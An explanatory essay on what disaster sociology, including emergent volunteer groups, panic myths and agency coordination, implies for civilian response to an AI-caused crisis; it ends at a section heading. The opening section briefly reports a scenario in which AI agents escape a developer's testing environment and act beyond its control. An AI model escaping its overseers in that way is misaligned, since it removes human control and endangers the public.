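# What disaster sociology implies for organising civilian response to an AI-caused crisis

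## The crisis in question and the basic terms of disaster research

Disaster sociology studies how people, households, volunteer groups and public agencies act when an event such as a flood, earthquake or explosion upends the ordinary life of a community. The field took shape in the United States in the 1950s, and its researchers have since carried out many hundreds of field studies, mostly of natural disasters and industrial accidents. Whether their findings can guide the response to an emergency caused by AI systems is a newer question, and it has become a practical one because some of the people who build those systems now expect such an emergency soon.

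### AI-caused crises and civilian response

An AI-caused crisis is an emergency in which the actions, failure or misuse of AI systems disrupt essential services or endanger many people. Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately working through what would follow such a catastrophe. They think the most likely event is a large cyberattack that shuts down access to financial services, internet connections, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi in October 2026 that they expected something major within six to twelve months.

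That is the opinion of unnamed people inside the industry, given without a method that an outsider could check. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company's exercises do not treat any scenario as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. The executives are preparing for a public and political revolt after the event, and most of their effort goes into educating members of Congress. Curi mentions no preparation for relief, such as planning how people would buy food while card payments were down or who would tell them whether the water was safe.

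A cyberattack on banks or power stations could begin in different ways, and Curi gives two. A swarm of AI agents, programs that take actions on computers without step-by-step instructions, could break out of a developer's internal testing environment and act outside the developer's control. Or a person could use publicly available models for a purpose their makers did not foresee. On a smaller scale, a hacker from China has allegedly already used AI tools, some of them built on the Chinese DeepSeek models, to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. The definition also covers the breakdown of a system that a bank or grid operator relies on, even when there is no attacker and no AI has escaped.

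The three origins may look the same at first to people who have lost electricity. The origin matters more to whoever has to end the crisis, because a model that has escaped its owner's control may keep acting during the repairs, while a failed system will usually stay on the machines where its owner was running it.

Civilian response is the work that the public, volunteers, firms, civil agencies and experts outside government do to limit harm and restore services. Those who do it include a technician rebuilding a payment server, a city water department, a church handing out meals and a neighbour checking on an elderly man whose phone is dead. The term excludes military action against an attacker.

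### The Disaster Research Center

Much of the vocabulary for describing such work comes from the Disaster Research Center, which the sociologists E. L. Quarantelli, Russell Dynes and Eugene Haas founded at Ohio State University in 1963 and which moved to the University of Delaware in 1985. The centre began during the Cold War, when, according to the University of Delaware, the US Office of Civil Defense wanted to know how the public would behave in a nuclear confrontation. The researchers soon widened the question to storms, wildfires, industrial accidents and epidemics. Earlier scholars had looked mainly at victims. According to *History And Current Activities Of The Disaster Research Center*, the new centre instead set out to analyse how emergency organisations prepared for a community-wide emergency and what they did when one came.

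The centre usually sends a field team while the response is still running. Its researchers were at work in New York within 48 hours of the attack on the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001. *Rebel Food…Renegade Supplies* (Kendra and Wachtendorf, 2002) describes their two months of fieldwork, which included more than 750 hours of observation and informal interviews at the city's emergency operations centre, the warehouse for donated goods, the centre for victims' families and the command posts near the ruins. The team also took over 500 photographs and repeatedly drew the layout of the operations centre to record how it changed.

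Quarantelli (1993), in *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters*, counted more than 535 field studies of natural and technological disasters by 1993. *The Disaster Research Center at the University of Delaware* (2019) put the number of quick-response deployments at about 700. Few bodies of evidence on emergencies are as large or as close to the events. But this evidence has a weakness when used to compare ways of organising a response, because a team that arrives after the impact sees a town only under the arrangements it happened to have.

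### Four types of organisation in one flood

*A Perspective on Disaster Planning* (Dynes, Quarantelli and Kreps, 1972) draws on more than 100 community disasters that the centre had studied over seven years. It classifies the groups that respond by whether their disaster tasks are ones they perform anyway, and whether their members work within relationships that existed before the disaster. This gives four types, shown here with the 1972 examples.

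| | Old structure | New structure |
|---|---|---|
| **Regular tasks** | *Established*: a city fire department fights fires after an earthquake | *Expanding*: Red Cross volunteers run a hurricane shelter under the chapter's permanent staff |
| **New tasks** | *Extending*: a construction company digs through debris for survivors of a tornado | *Emergent*: a city manager, a civil defence director, a highway patrol officer and an army engineer form an ad hoc group to coordinate a flood response |

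The types tend to arrive in order. Established organisations start at once, and if they can cope alone the event remains a local emergency. Expanding organisations follow more slowly, because a small permanent core has to absorb many volunteers. Most extending organisations come later still, once somebody has found a task that suits their equipment or skills. The more important emergent groups usually appear last, often because the other three types are at work and nobody is coordinating them. Members of emergent groups need not be amateurs. As in the grid's example, officials who have never worked as a unit become an emergent group when they start to do so.

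All four types appeared in Mayschoß, a wine village of about 800 people in the Ahr valley in western Germany, during the floods of July 2021. Dittmer and Lorenz (2024) reconstructed the events there in *Emergent, extending, expanding and established citizen disaster response*. On 14 July the village fire brigade, some 20 firefighters, warned residents and put up flood barriers until about 1:15 the next morning, when the danger to its members forced it to stop. Six people died that night. At daybreak the village had no electricity and could be reached only by difficult forest paths over the hills.

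The brigade was the established organisation, doing its usual work under its usual officers. The winegrowers' cooperative, which dates from 1868, was the extending organisation. It directed clean-up work through the chat groups normally used to organise the grape harvest, and used its cellars and salesrooms to distribute food. Dittmer and Lorenz class the municipal administration as expanding, because it carried on routine tasks inside a new structure. The administration fits that category less well than a Red Cross chapter does, since it did not grow around a core in the same way.

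That new structure was the emergent group, a crisis management team that residents set up under a local police officer trained in staff work. It restored roads, distributed food and electricity, and arranged medical care. It held daily public meetings in a church building on high ground, and a youth group delivered its leaflets door to door. Outside professional units reached the village only after about a week, and the team stayed in charge when they arrived. The federal police, the armed forces and the federal technical relief agency each reported to the team's evening meeting and took their assignments there.

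So the emergent group was, unusually, running the response before most of the professionals had arrived, and it included members of the other three types of group. Other researchers have found similar mixtures elsewhere. The grid is more useful for describing what a group is doing at a given moment than for classifying groups permanently. The account of how well the team worked should be treated with more caution, because most of it comes from a five-hour group interview with the team's core members. Dittmer and Lorenz acknowledge that they have little evidence from the professionals' side.

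### Convergence, and the two kinds of demand

Mayschoß's success created a new burden. Between 100 and 300 outside helpers arrived each day, sometimes more, and many blocked the roads or stood around where nobody needed them. The team had to set up reporting points, collect requests for labour and find people to match helpers with those requests.

Convergence is disaster researchers' term for the movement of people, supplies and messages towards a disaster, whether or not anyone has asked for them. Charles Fritz and J. H. Mathewson first treated the idea in full in 1957. According to Kendra and Wachtendorf's summary, Fritz and Mathewson distinguished movement into the stricken area from movement towards particular points within it, and listed five kinds of people who come: returning residents, anxious relatives, helpers, the curious and those out to exploit the event. Kendra and Wachtendorf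 added a sixth from New York in 2001, the supporters who gathered with flags and banners to cheer the rescue workers. Emergency managers there coined "rebel food" and "renegade supplies" for gifts that reached the site outside official channels.

Convergence can both help and hinder a response. Volunteers may already be on the spot and may have skills that the agencies lack, but somebody has to check who they are, brief them and give them work. In a computer emergency, much of the convergence would presumably consist of messages and offers of technical help, which would not block roads but would still take up responders' attention.

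Managing helpers is work that the flood itself did not create. Dynes and colleagues build their advice to planners on this distinction. Agent-generated demands come from the hazard, and the 1972 list has eight of them:

- warning
- preparation before impact
- search and rescue
- care of the injured and the dead
- food, clothing and shelter
- restoration of essential services
- protection against continuing threats
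- community order

Response-generated demands come from the effort to meet the first set. Responders have to communicate, keep assessing the situation, mobilise and use people and materials, coordinate, and settle who has authority. Finding work for 300 strangers was a demand of this kind, while lifting people off roofs in Mayschoß belonged to the first set.

The distinction between agent-generated and response-generated demands is useful for a crisis without physical destruction. An attack that halted payments would require little search and rescue but a lot of work to restore services, so the list of agent-generated demands would need rewriting. The response-generated demands would change much less, because any response involving many organisations requires communication, assessment and coordination. Ways of organising a response differ mostly in how they handle these demands.

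### Emergency, disaster and catastrophe

Quarantelli (2000) argued in *Emergencies, Disasters and Catastrophes Are Different Phenomena* that these events differ in kind, not only in their number of victims. A single agency, or a few that know each other, can handle an everyday emergency by routine. A disaster disrupts the community's routines and needs many organisations to work together, which changes the work in four ways.

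In a disaster, each organisation must deal quickly with many unfamiliar ones. A study of one large plant fire in Canada found almost 350 organisations at the scene. Organisations also lose some of their autonomy, and their standards of performance change, as when a hospital gives each patient less care to treat more people. The line between public and private blurs because authorities requisition goods and firms volunteer them.

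A catastrophe differs from a disaster in four further respects. Most of the community's buildings suffer heavy damage, including the bases of the emergency services. Local officials cannot do their usual jobs. Nearly all everyday functions stop at once. Neighbouring places cannot help, because the event has hit them as well. Hurricane Hugo was a catastrophe on St. Croix in the US Virgin Islands, where it destroyed or badly damaged more than 90 percent of the homes. The Mexico City earthquake of 1985 was a major disaster but not a catastrophe, because the city lost under two percent of its housing and most people who lost their homes could stay with relatives. The distinction depends on the loss relative to the size of the community, so 50 ruined houses may be a minor matter for a metropolis and a catastrophe for a village.

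After Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, Quarantelli added two more differences in an essay for the Social Science Research Council, *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*. In a catastrophe the national media do far more to shape what people believe is happening, and national politicians become directly involved.

An AI-caused crisis could fall into any of the three classes. The South Korean bank thefts were an emergency for two banks and their customers. A week without payments in one city would be a disaster. A failure of power or communications across a whole country is harder to classify. It could stop everyday functions everywhere and leave no unaffected neighbour to send help, but houses and fire stations would still be standing. Quarantelli's criteria come from events that damage buildings, and his essay on Katrina left open how to classify deliberate attacks. In 1972,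 Dynes and colleagues had set massive blackouts aside because they were rare and would need far more than local planning. For a nationwide blackout, the useful part of the definition of catastrophe is that local organisations cannot work and neighbouring places cannot help.

### Four ways to organise the response

Each of the four arrangements open to a community facing such an event puts its trust in something different.

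- **Improvised response** means that people with no assigned role, or with no plan that fits, work out what to do while the event is under way.
- **Formal plans with a chain of command** assign roles, powers and triggers beforehand and run the response through one structure, which in the United States is usually the Incident Command System, a standard scheme with fixed functions.
- **Reserve teams** consist of people whom an organisation recruits and trains in calm times and who agree to come when it calls them up.
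- **Liaisons** are named people or offices that keep contact between organisations before a crisis and during it.

Planned and improvised responses can exist side by side. In Mayschoß the fire brigade had an operations plan for a flood that cut off the village, and its trained local members turned out when the alarm went. The crisis team was improvised, and from the second week every outside organisation that arrived had to send a representative to its 6 p.m. meeting.

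## How people behave in disasters and how volunteer groups form

The residents of Mayschoß organised their own relief before outside help could reach them, as disaster researchers have come to expect. Officials and journalists often expect instead that crowds will flee in panic, survivors will be too dazed to look after themselves, and people will loot. In his 1993 summary, Quarantelli compared these expectations with four decades of field research, including work from about three dozen countries, and judged them wrong in almost every respect. However, he gave few numbers and had spent his career arguing this view, so his claims need checking against individual studies.

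### Panic

People disagree about panic partly because they define it differently. Quarantelli accepted that almost anyone in serious danger will be afraid, but he used "panic" to mean wild flight, aimless running about or hysterical collapse, which he found extremely rare in community-wide disasters. Running from a fire is not panic by this definition, since it may be the most sensible thing to do. Survivors usually look for relatives and friends, and many people head towards the damage. Those who evacuate mostly travel as families, and they have far fewer traffic accidents than drivers do in normal times, according to *Some Legal and Criminal Implications of Research Findings* (Quarantelli, 1988).

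Panic flight does happen, usually among a few people and over a short distance. In 1988 Quarantelli named four conditions that have to come together:

- People are in a confined space.
- They see an immediate and serious threat to themselves.
- They believe that they can still get out.
- They feel that they are on their own.

A fire in a nightclub or hotel can meet all four conditions. A flooded town seldom does, because most people there have room to move and neighbours around them. The fourth condition fits a later account, *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* (Drury, Carter and colleagues, 2019), which traces the public's behaviour in emergencies to shared identities and norms. Someone who feels part of a group is not alone in the sense of the fourth condition, even among strangers.

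A more common problem is that people do not believe the danger is real. They tend to explain the first signs as something ordinary, for example by mistaking a distant explosion for a lorry backfiring. Researchers call this normalcy bias. Official warnings seldom convince people at once, because they first check them with others, especially people close to them. Officials who believe the myth of panic sometimes hold back a warning for fear of a stampede, which can delay people's response further.

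### Rescue and self-help

In 1993 Quarantelli wrote that survivors begin to search for victims before the impact is fully over, and that they typically carry out over 90 percent of rescues. He cited no study for the figure, and the nearest support comes from earthquakes. A study of seven settlements after the 1980 earthquake in southern Italy found that untrained survivors from the same village had saved 90 percent of the people rescued from collapsed buildings. Twigg and Mosel (2017) include that study in their review of 120 documents, *Emergent groups and spontaneous volunteers in urban disaster response*. They found estimates between 60 and 90 percent for the 1995 Kobe earthquake in Japan. They also mention a claim that survivors freed about 300,000 people after the 1976 Tangshan earthquake in China, but no research has confirmed it.

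Neighbours do so much of this work because the chance of surviving under rubble falls steeply with time. Rescuers save most lives in the first 24 hours, often before professional teams can get through blocked streets. Neighbours also know who lives in a building and where those people are likely to be at that hour.

Ninety percent is the upper end of the range for earthquakes, and it may be too high for slower events. *The Impact of Social Media on Disaster Volunteerism* (Demiroz and Akbas, 2022) reports that local, state and federal responders rescued more than 122,000 people when Hurricane Harvey flooded parts of Texas in 2017. It gives no matching count for volunteers, so their share of the rescues is unknown. But a flood that rises over several days gives professionals time to arrive with boats and helicopters, which an earthquake does not.

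Survivors also find most of their own shelter, food and water, mainly through relatives and friends. Quarantelli found that formal relief organisations are among the last places most victims turn for help. A survey after the 1999 Marmara earthquake in Turkey partly supports this. Of the victims questioned, 34 percent got most of their immediate help from family and neighbours or through their own efforts, while 10.3 percent named the state authorities. More than half gave neither answer, so the survey shows that the state was a minor source of help, but not that families and neighbours could meet most needs.

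Quarantelli recognised that self-help has limits. Neighbours can pull a person out of a collapsed building, but they cannot perform major surgery or restore electric power, and they are poorly placed to test water for pollution. He held that organisations are needed for these jobs, and also to issue warnings, set priorities and coordinate help from outside. He also held that most of the trouble in the emergency phase comes from the organisations trying to help rather than from the victims.

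He was equally firm that disasters very rarely cause severe mental illness. Sleeplessness and anxiety are common, but in his account they pass without treatment and seldom stop people from working. He may have understated the risk to helpers, since Twigg and Mosel report that volunteers without training or experience of disasters may be more likely to develop post-traumatic stress disorder.

### Looting, fraud and exclusion

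Quarantelli reported in a 1988 paper that looting is rare in disasters and apparently absent from many, though almost everyone in a stricken area hears stories of it. Looters generally act alone, take things of little value and come from outside the community. Some have been members of the security forces sent to prevent looting. He contrasted this with the American riots of the late 1960s, when local residents looted openly, chose their targets and had their neighbours' support.

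Crime as a whole also tends to fall during the emergency, sometimes well below its everyday level. Quarantelli accepted that part of the fall, for example in parking offences, is due to overstretched police recording less crime, but he noted that surveys of residents do not show a rise in victims either.

News reports of widespread looting and violence in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 seemed to contradict the view that people mostly help each other in disasters. In *Rising to the Challenges of a Catastrophe* (2006), Rodríguez, Trainor and Quarantelli examined hotels, hospitals, neighbourhood groups, rescue teams and the joint government field office, and concluded that helpful behaviour far outweighed antisocial behaviour. All three worked at the Disaster Research Center, so their study was not an independent check on the centre's earlier findings. Twigg and Mosel note that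 some volunteers in New Orleans felt they had to challenge racial bias among local police.

Researchers have documented other exceptions. Quarantelli warned in 1988 that theft will stay common after a disaster in places where it is already common and few people condemn it. The few instances then known were outside the United States. After the 2010 earthquake in Concepción, Chile, some groups may have formed to loot, and residents of some neighbourhoods closed off their streets because they feared looters. Fraud can be more extensive than looting, but it comes later, when people file false damage claims and contractors fail to carry out repairs.

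Solidarity within a group can also leave others without help. After the 2010 Haitian earthquake, well-connected groups in Port-au-Prince obtained shelter materials through their contacts with aid agencies, while poorer people without such contacts got too little. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, social connections sped up recovery for some people in Tamil Nadu, India, while women, migrants, Muslims and Dalits (the lowest group in the caste order) faced higher barriers. Crime statistics would not record this exclusion, so a researcher checking only for panic and looting could easily miss it.

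### When new groups form

Most of the help described so far comes from individuals and families. Emergent groups, which did not exist before the disaster, are harder to explain because strangers or near-strangers have to agree on a task and divide it between them. Forrest (1974), in *Structural Differentiation in Emergent Groups*, assumed that such groups form when a crisis creates a recognisable need that existing organisations cannot or will not meet. He used this assumption to find groups after the 1970 California brush fires, asking officials which needs were going unmet and following up their answers.

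A search of that kind cannot test the assumption because it misses places where a need went unmet and nobody organised. *Group Emergence in Community Crises* (1969) is better designed to test it. It compares five community crises, three in which new groups emerged and two in which none did, and sorts the conditions that favour new groups into social-psychological, cultural and structural ones. Five cases are too few to establish how much each set of conditions matters, but the two without new groups are evidence that a crisis alone does not always produce them.

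The findings Twigg and Mosel collected fit the same headings, although they did not arrange them that way. The social-psychological conditions are that people have to believe that the agencies cannot cope and that citizens should act. Previous experience of disasters also seems to make people readier to act. Cultural conditions include shared values and a sense of duty to the community. Structural conditions include agencies that have not yet mobilised, poor coordination between them and slow decisions. Existing ties among relatives, neighbours and colleagues influence how a group forms and what it does. In 1995, miners and oil and gas workers on the Russian island of Sakhalin used their own equipment to free earthquake victims from buildings.

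### Structure, tasks and lifespan

Forrest identified five groups after the fires, which killed 13 people and destroyed about 400 houses. He interviewed at least four participants in each group, partly to check their accounts against one another.

| Group | Main task | Leadership | Lifespan, actual or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego support group | Registering evacuees, then looking after firefighters | Two coordinators, one for days and one for nights | One week |
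| Malibu Community Action | Rebuilding and preventing mudslides | A local architect with full control | Until the end of January |
| Malibu Emergency Center | Food and clothing for families who had lost homes | Two co-chairs | Until the end of January |
| Harbison Canyon Center | Relief goods, and refreshments for firefighters | A thrift-shop organiser with about five helpers | Through the autumn and rainy season |
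| Crest Fire Victim Center | Relief goods and temporary housing | The president of the parent-teacher association, with ten core volunteers | About a month |

The San Diego group formed on a Sunday, when evacuation orders sent residents to the county's civil defence headquarters, which had too few staff to register them properly. Volunteers set up tables and card files, but evacuees filled the corridors until one volunteer climbed onto a table and asked them to form lines. From then on, the other volunteers came to him for decisions. Evacuees had stopped arriving by that evening. On Monday firefighters began to arrive in need of food and rest, so the group reorganised to provide beds, meals and laundry. By Wednesday it had five departments and kept 15 people on duty at all times. It closed after a week, when the fire was contained and residents had gone home.

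The organiser in the small town of Crest had lived through the Hungarian revolution of 1956 and ran a dressmaking business. She opened a file on each family that had lost its home, signed every order for goods and persuaded churches to pay rent for families who could not afford the higher prices elsewhere. She relied on people whose abilities she already knew, so the new group started with much of its skill and trust already in place. The same was true in Malibu, where women who had worked together on church and community projects ran the emergency centre like a thrift shop.

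Forrest's groups had more structure than the usual description suggests. Stallings and Quarantelli (1985), as summarised by Demiroz and Akbas, described groups of private citizens with a flat structure, no office and little distinction between leaders and the rest, most of which last for hours or a few days. They divided these groups into those that assess damage, those that carry out operations such as distributing food, and those that coordinate. Much of the difference is probably due to Forrest finding his groups largely through officials, who were more likely to know about a relief centre with a telephone and a named organiser than about neighbours who spent an afternoon clearing a road. Some needs also last longer than others. Montano (2014), in *Formation and Lifespans of Emergent Recovery Groups in Post-Katrina New Orleans*, studied groups that formed for the recovery, which goes on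 long after the last rescue.

### How many people help, and what they do

After the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in the San Francisco area, O'Brien and Mileti (1992) surveyed residents of two of the affected counties and estimated that 60 to 70 percent of the citizens, or about 650,000 people, had taken part in the emergency response. Twigg and Mosel compare this with an estimate of 10 percent, or two million people, for Mexico City after its 1985 earthquake. The gap probably doesn't mean that Californians were six times as willing to help, because the Mexican figure covers voluntary work, while the Californian one covers emergency response activities in general, which is probably a wider category. In both estimates, the helpers far outnumber any emergency service.

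After Hurricane Ian hit Florida in September 2022, Remington, Remington and colleagues studied civilians who did a first responder's job before the official services arrived or in their place. *The Rise of the Zero Responder* (2026) calls them "zero responders". The team surveyed 192 of them in ten counties and interviewed 30 more helpers and 34 emergency managers and other officials. They also read 272 news reports, social media posts and government documents.

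Fifty-five percent of the survey respondents had delivered food or water, and 48 percent had taken part in search and rescue. About a third had checked on people's welfare, and a similar share had cleared debris. Others moved livestock out of flooded pastures. In rural places, neighbours often acted without being asked, while churches and local businesses reached people outside their usual circles. Fewer than half said they were confident in the government's response.

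These percentages cover only people who helped, so they don't measure what share of Florida's residents did. Remington and colleagues recruited through social media and a network of civilian responders, which favoured people who were online and already active. The network may attract people who do search and rescue, which could explain why half of the sample had done it. Distrust of government could also be higher in such a network.

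The study also depends on memory. The university's ethics board approved it nearly eight weeks after the storm, and Remington and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have misremembered events or made themselves look good. Most of the older fieldwork has the same problem. Quarantelli defended the method in 1988, arguing that people remember a disaster more vividly than ordinary days, and that researchers can check each account against other witnesses, radio recordings and organisations' logs. Those checks work well for when a road was cleared or who ran a shelter, but less well for motives and for acts that a respondent would be ashamed to report, so interviews probably understate selfish behaviour. Crime figures and the physical evidence on rescues are less affected by this bias.

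### Online groups

Participants told Remington and colleagues that Facebook was "the new 911", the American emergency number, because volunteers often saw a post about a stranded family before official channels could respond. Groups that form online also leave dated records, so researchers can rely less on people's memories. Demiroz and Akbas used such records to study Facebook groups created around Hurricane Harvey. They found 195 groups, of which 169 were accessible, and had collected data from 74 when Facebook restricted researchers' access.

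Three of the 74 groups appeared the day before landfall, 45 during the impact, 15 in the immediate aftermath and 11 over the following two months. The largest category, with 25 groups, shared information, while 14 groups dealt with supplies and eight with animals. Two were unrelated to the hurricane.

The online groups could be far larger than the older kind. The Cajun Navy, a volunteer rescue network, had a group with more than 12,000 members. Some online groups also had some hierarchy, because a moderator can set rules and delete posts. Posting usually peaked within a few days of a group's creation and then fell sharply, but most kinds of group rarely shut down and still had a few posts months later.

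A page that is still online is weak evidence that a group is still working, because leaving it up takes no effort. Membership size is also an unreliable sign. Two of the information groups had only one member each, and a large group may depend on the few members who post. Earlier researchers counted only people who had worked together, so their numbers are not directly comparable with online membership counts.

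Online groups can also connect people who would not otherwise meet, including officials. During the 2013 bushfires in Tasmania, Australia, a woman asked friends and family on Facebook what was happening, then set up a page to organise the answers. The page became a channel between residents, volunteers and the authorities. These groups all depend on working phones, electricity and internet connections. During Hurricane Harvey, many people turned to Facebook because the emergency lines were busy, but losing the network itself would have been a more serious failure.

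### Poorer countries and longer crises

Most of the studies come from a few wealthy countries. Quarantelli acknowledged in 1988 that most of the fieldwork was American and dealt with sudden disasters. Twigg and Mosel found a similar imbalance nearly thirty years later and deliberately looked for cases in poorer countries, which mostly show the same early pattern. In Sri Lanka and Thailand, people from nearby areas did almost all the life-saving work in the first day or two after the 2004 tsunami. In 2013 a small group of young Sudanese mobilised more than 7,000 volunteers within a few weeks of floods around Khartoum. Local groups in Myanmar, working across ethnic and religious lines, helped an estimated 350,000 survivors of Cyclone Nargis in 2008.

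Quarantelli proposed that individual behaviour varies least between societies, and that differences grow as one moves from families to organisations and governments. The international cases fit his proposal on rescue and mutual aid. But researchers tend to write about large and successful volunteer efforts, so places where little help emerged are probably missing from the record.

The gap is wider for long crises. Twigg and Mosel found that researchers know very little about emergent groups in emergencies that drag on, or in cities with violent conflict or failing governments. Coelho Da Silva, Zejnilović and colleagues studied eight dispersed groups that formed during the COVID-19 pandemic to design and distribute medical supplies, and found that making do with the materials at hand helped members coordinate. Those groups had a product to make and members who could work remotely. A neighbour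 who shares food for three days may not be able to do so for three months, and field studies of floods and earthquakes offer little evidence on when that kind of help runs out.

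## How formal agencies behave and where coordination breaks down

Police and fire departments, hospitals, utilities, emergency management offices and bodies such as the Red Cross are responsible for the jobs that neighbours cannot do. Quarantelli attributed most problems in the emergency period to these organisations because he thought disasters mainly disrupt the routines of groups. A survivor still knows how to look for a relative, but a hospital depends on shifts, procedures and familiar contacts, and a disaster can disrupt all of them at once.

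This finding is a judgement drawn from many field studies. Quarantelli gave no tally of problems and their causes, and the Disaster Research Center had set out to study organisations, so its teams were well placed to notice organisational failures. Organisations also take on the hardest tasks, so some problems would arise even if everyone performed well. The specific problems researchers describe are more useful than the overall ranking, because planners can act on them.

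### What agencies do well

Officials sometimes fear that their staff will leave their posts to look after their families. Quarantelli reported that this conflict of loyalties causes stress but seldom makes people abandon important duties. His evidence is strongest for senior officials and for jobs that are plainly needed in a crisis, and weaker for others, such as payroll clerks. *Organizational Response To The Mexico City Earthquake of 1985* reports that American and Mexican researchers also found agency staff carrying out their usual roles.

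Agencies also keep doing their everyday work. Firefighters still fight fires, telephone engineers still repair lines, and hardly anyone disputes whose job these are. The chain of command inside an established agency very rarely collapses. When senior officials are out of reach, people lower down make decisions they would normally pass upwards, even in rigid bureaucracies.

However, dedicated officials in key positions tend to stay on duty far too long, and their decisions get worse as they tire. Their successors often lack vital information, because people seldom write things down at the height of a crisis.

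### Late information and tasks without an owner

Agencies often start slowly because they do not know what has happened. In the disasters Quarantelli reviewed, the information often existed but reached the wrong person. The head nurse in an emergency room may hear what has happened long before the officials who need to know, who are waiting for a report through the usual channel. Residents ring the organisations they know, so inquiries swamp a few switchboards, whose staff may not have the answer. Broken radios and telephones were seldom the main obstacle, because most equipment survives all but the most extreme events and people soon find substitutes such as amateur radio or messengers on foot.

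In normal times no community agency searches a whole district for survivors, compiles long lists of missing people or handles large numbers of bodies, so during a disaster someone has to take on these jobs, find out what they involve and then find the staff.

Unfamiliar tasks can strain relations even between agencies that work well together. Police and firefighters may have years of practice at recovering a few bodies from car crashes, but no agreed way to divide the work when there are hundreds. They worked out their everyday arrangements gradually, by trial and error, and they have no time to do that in a disaster.

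### Loss of control and changed standards

*Twenty Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing* (Quarantelli, 1994) gives examples of how organisations lose autonomy in a disaster. A mayor or police chief can declare a state of disaster, after which barricades may stop people from reaching their own property. In the United States, the federal Environmental Protection Agency may take control of the site of a chemical accident. A corporation's head office may make decisions that it would normally leave to the managers of a local plant.

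Agencies often dispute who is responsible for what during a disaster. Local police regard guarding an area as their job, so they tend to resent outside police or soldiers who set up roadblocks or issue passes. A new relief group that takes on an established agency's task will almost certainly face questions about its right to do so. Agencies can ignore vague or overlapping responsibilities in normal times, but somebody has to settle them in a disaster.

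Professional habits can also cause harm when the standards of performance change. Fire departments train to arrive quickly and get to work, but if an unidentified chemical is burning, it may be better to wait until someone knows what it is. Quarantelli warned that crews who apply their everyday standard can turn a minor chemical accident into a major one.

After an explosion with hundreds of casualties, ambulance crews need to sort patients by urgency and spread them among hospitals. Rushing each patient to hospital, which makes sense after a car crash, can overload one emergency room while others have space. The Disaster Research Center found that less seriously injured people tended to get treatment first and that some medical facilities were likely to go underused.

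### Working with strangers at Nanticoke

Organisations have to solve these problems alongside other organisations they have never dealt with. Researchers counted 346 organisations involved in a 1990 plant fire near Nanticoke, Canada. The count included any organisation that was at the fire, was inside the evacuation perimeter or had to pass a police checkpoint to take part.

The count of 346 organisations uses a broad definition. Some may have done no more than deliver supplies, so the number that needed to coordinate closely was probably much smaller. Even so, 346 organisations form almost 60,000 possible pairs, and no official could have known more than a small part of that network beforehand. Quarantelli thought that even a moderate disaster forces dozens of unfamiliar organisations to work together.

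In normal times, organisations often form new relationships slowly. During a disaster, a business may have to deal with a social service agency for the first time, and a local charity may have to find the right person in a distant ministry. Studies suggest that the more formal and bureaucratic an organisation is before the disaster, the more it struggles to change how it exchanges information with others.

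Nearly all agencies agree that they should coordinate, but they often mean different things by the word. Some mean telling other agencies what they are about to do, while others mean letting one agency or a few officials decide for everybody. Two agencies can sign an agreement to coordinate, each act on its own understanding of it, and then accuse each other of breaking it. Quarantelli considered centralised control a poor remedy for civilian disasters, which conflicts with the case for the Incident Command System.

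### Mexico City, 1985

The earthquake that struck Mexico City on 19 September 1985 killed thousands of people and damaged at least 100,000 building units. The city lost 30 percent of its hospital beds, and some of its main communications centres were in the worst-hit districts. In the first 24 hours the authorities could not work out the extent of the damage, according to the Mexican history magazine BiCentenario (2025).

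The American and Mexican researchers described a huge, complex and decentralised response. Agencies had enough resources but struggled to use them quickly and effectively. They mostly improvised instead of following their usual procedures, so the city's formal organisations behaved more like the new groups around them than one would expect from their organisation charts.

The estimate of two million volunteers comes from a survey in Quarantelli (1989), *Human Behavior in the Mexico City Earthquake*. Less than three weeks after the earthquake, interviewers asked 567 randomly selected residents of the metropolitan area what they and everyone else in their households had done, which gave information on 2,965 people. About 9.8 percent of the area's more than 20 million residents had volunteered in some way during those three weeks.

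If the percentage comes from the full household sample, it is based on about 290 volunteers. Respondents also had to know what their relatives had done, and some may have counted small favours that others left out. The true total could therefore differ from two million by several hundred thousand. Even one million volunteers would have been far more than any agency could have registered and supervised.

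The volunteers searched for survivors, cleared debris, gave medical aid, provided shelter and transport, and worked as translators, according to Lowe and Fothergill (2003). The survey found that richer residents volunteered considerably more than poorer ones, and men more than women. Younger adults did the most early volunteering, but teenagers were not a major source of help. After the first few hours, most volunteers came from outside the worst-hit areas. These findings contradicted press reports suggesting that volunteers were mostly young, poor and from the damaged neighbourhoods.

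Those differences matter to an agency that has to use these volunteers. Someone from across the city does not know a collapsed building as a neighbour does, and may not know the street. Richer volunteers may be more likely to own a car or speak a foreign language, although Quarantelli did not break down tasks by social class.

### The army's limited role

Mexico's Plan DN-III, which dates from the 1960s, assigned rescue work to the army and navy, and BiCentenario reports that President Miguel de la Madrid activated it after the earthquake. But Quarantelli wrote in 1994 that the army did not get the main responsibility in the capital, although the plans might have allowed it. He cited a 1990 study he had written with Dynes and Dennis Wenger.

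He attributed it to the principle of civilian control, which he considered typical of developed countries, where civil authorities keep command of military operations even in disasters. He was describing a general pattern and cited no particular decision by the president. His explanation is consistent with the plan's activation, since a president can send troops to help without giving generals authority over civilian agencies.

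After the 1985 Mexico City earthquake, soldiers cordoned off damaged areas but did not dig for survivors, according to Mexico News Daily's *How the 1985 Mexico City earthquake toppled Mexico’s decades-long ruling party*. Many residents rejected the military presence, as Global Voices' *A Devastating Earthquake in 1985 Gave Rise to an ‘Awakening’* (2015) describes. This may have been partly because soldiers had shot protesting students in 1968 in Tlatelolco, the district where a large apartment building collapsed in 1985. An agency's past conduct can limit what it is able to do during a disaster, whatever powers a plan gives it.

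### How residents judged the agencies

Residents told interviewers about many problems but seldom blamed particular officials or agencies. A second survey of 749 people a year later found no general rise in dissatisfaction. More than half of respondents thought eight of the emergency organisations had become better prepared. Quarantelli suggested that Mexicans were less inclined than Americans to blame organisations, partly because of different cultural values.

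People who lost relatives gave a harsher picture. *Waking from the Dream*, a history that covers the collapse in Tlatelolco, describes residents who accused the government of shirking the rescue and carried placards through the streets begging officials to help trapped parents and wives. Both accounts may be accurate. The directly affected neighbourhoods made up 3.2 percent of the federal district, so a sample of the whole metropolitan area would include few people who had waited beside a fallen building. Some respondents may also have hesitated to criticise the authorities to a stranger in a country that one party had ruled for decades.

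### How agencies treat spontaneous volunteers

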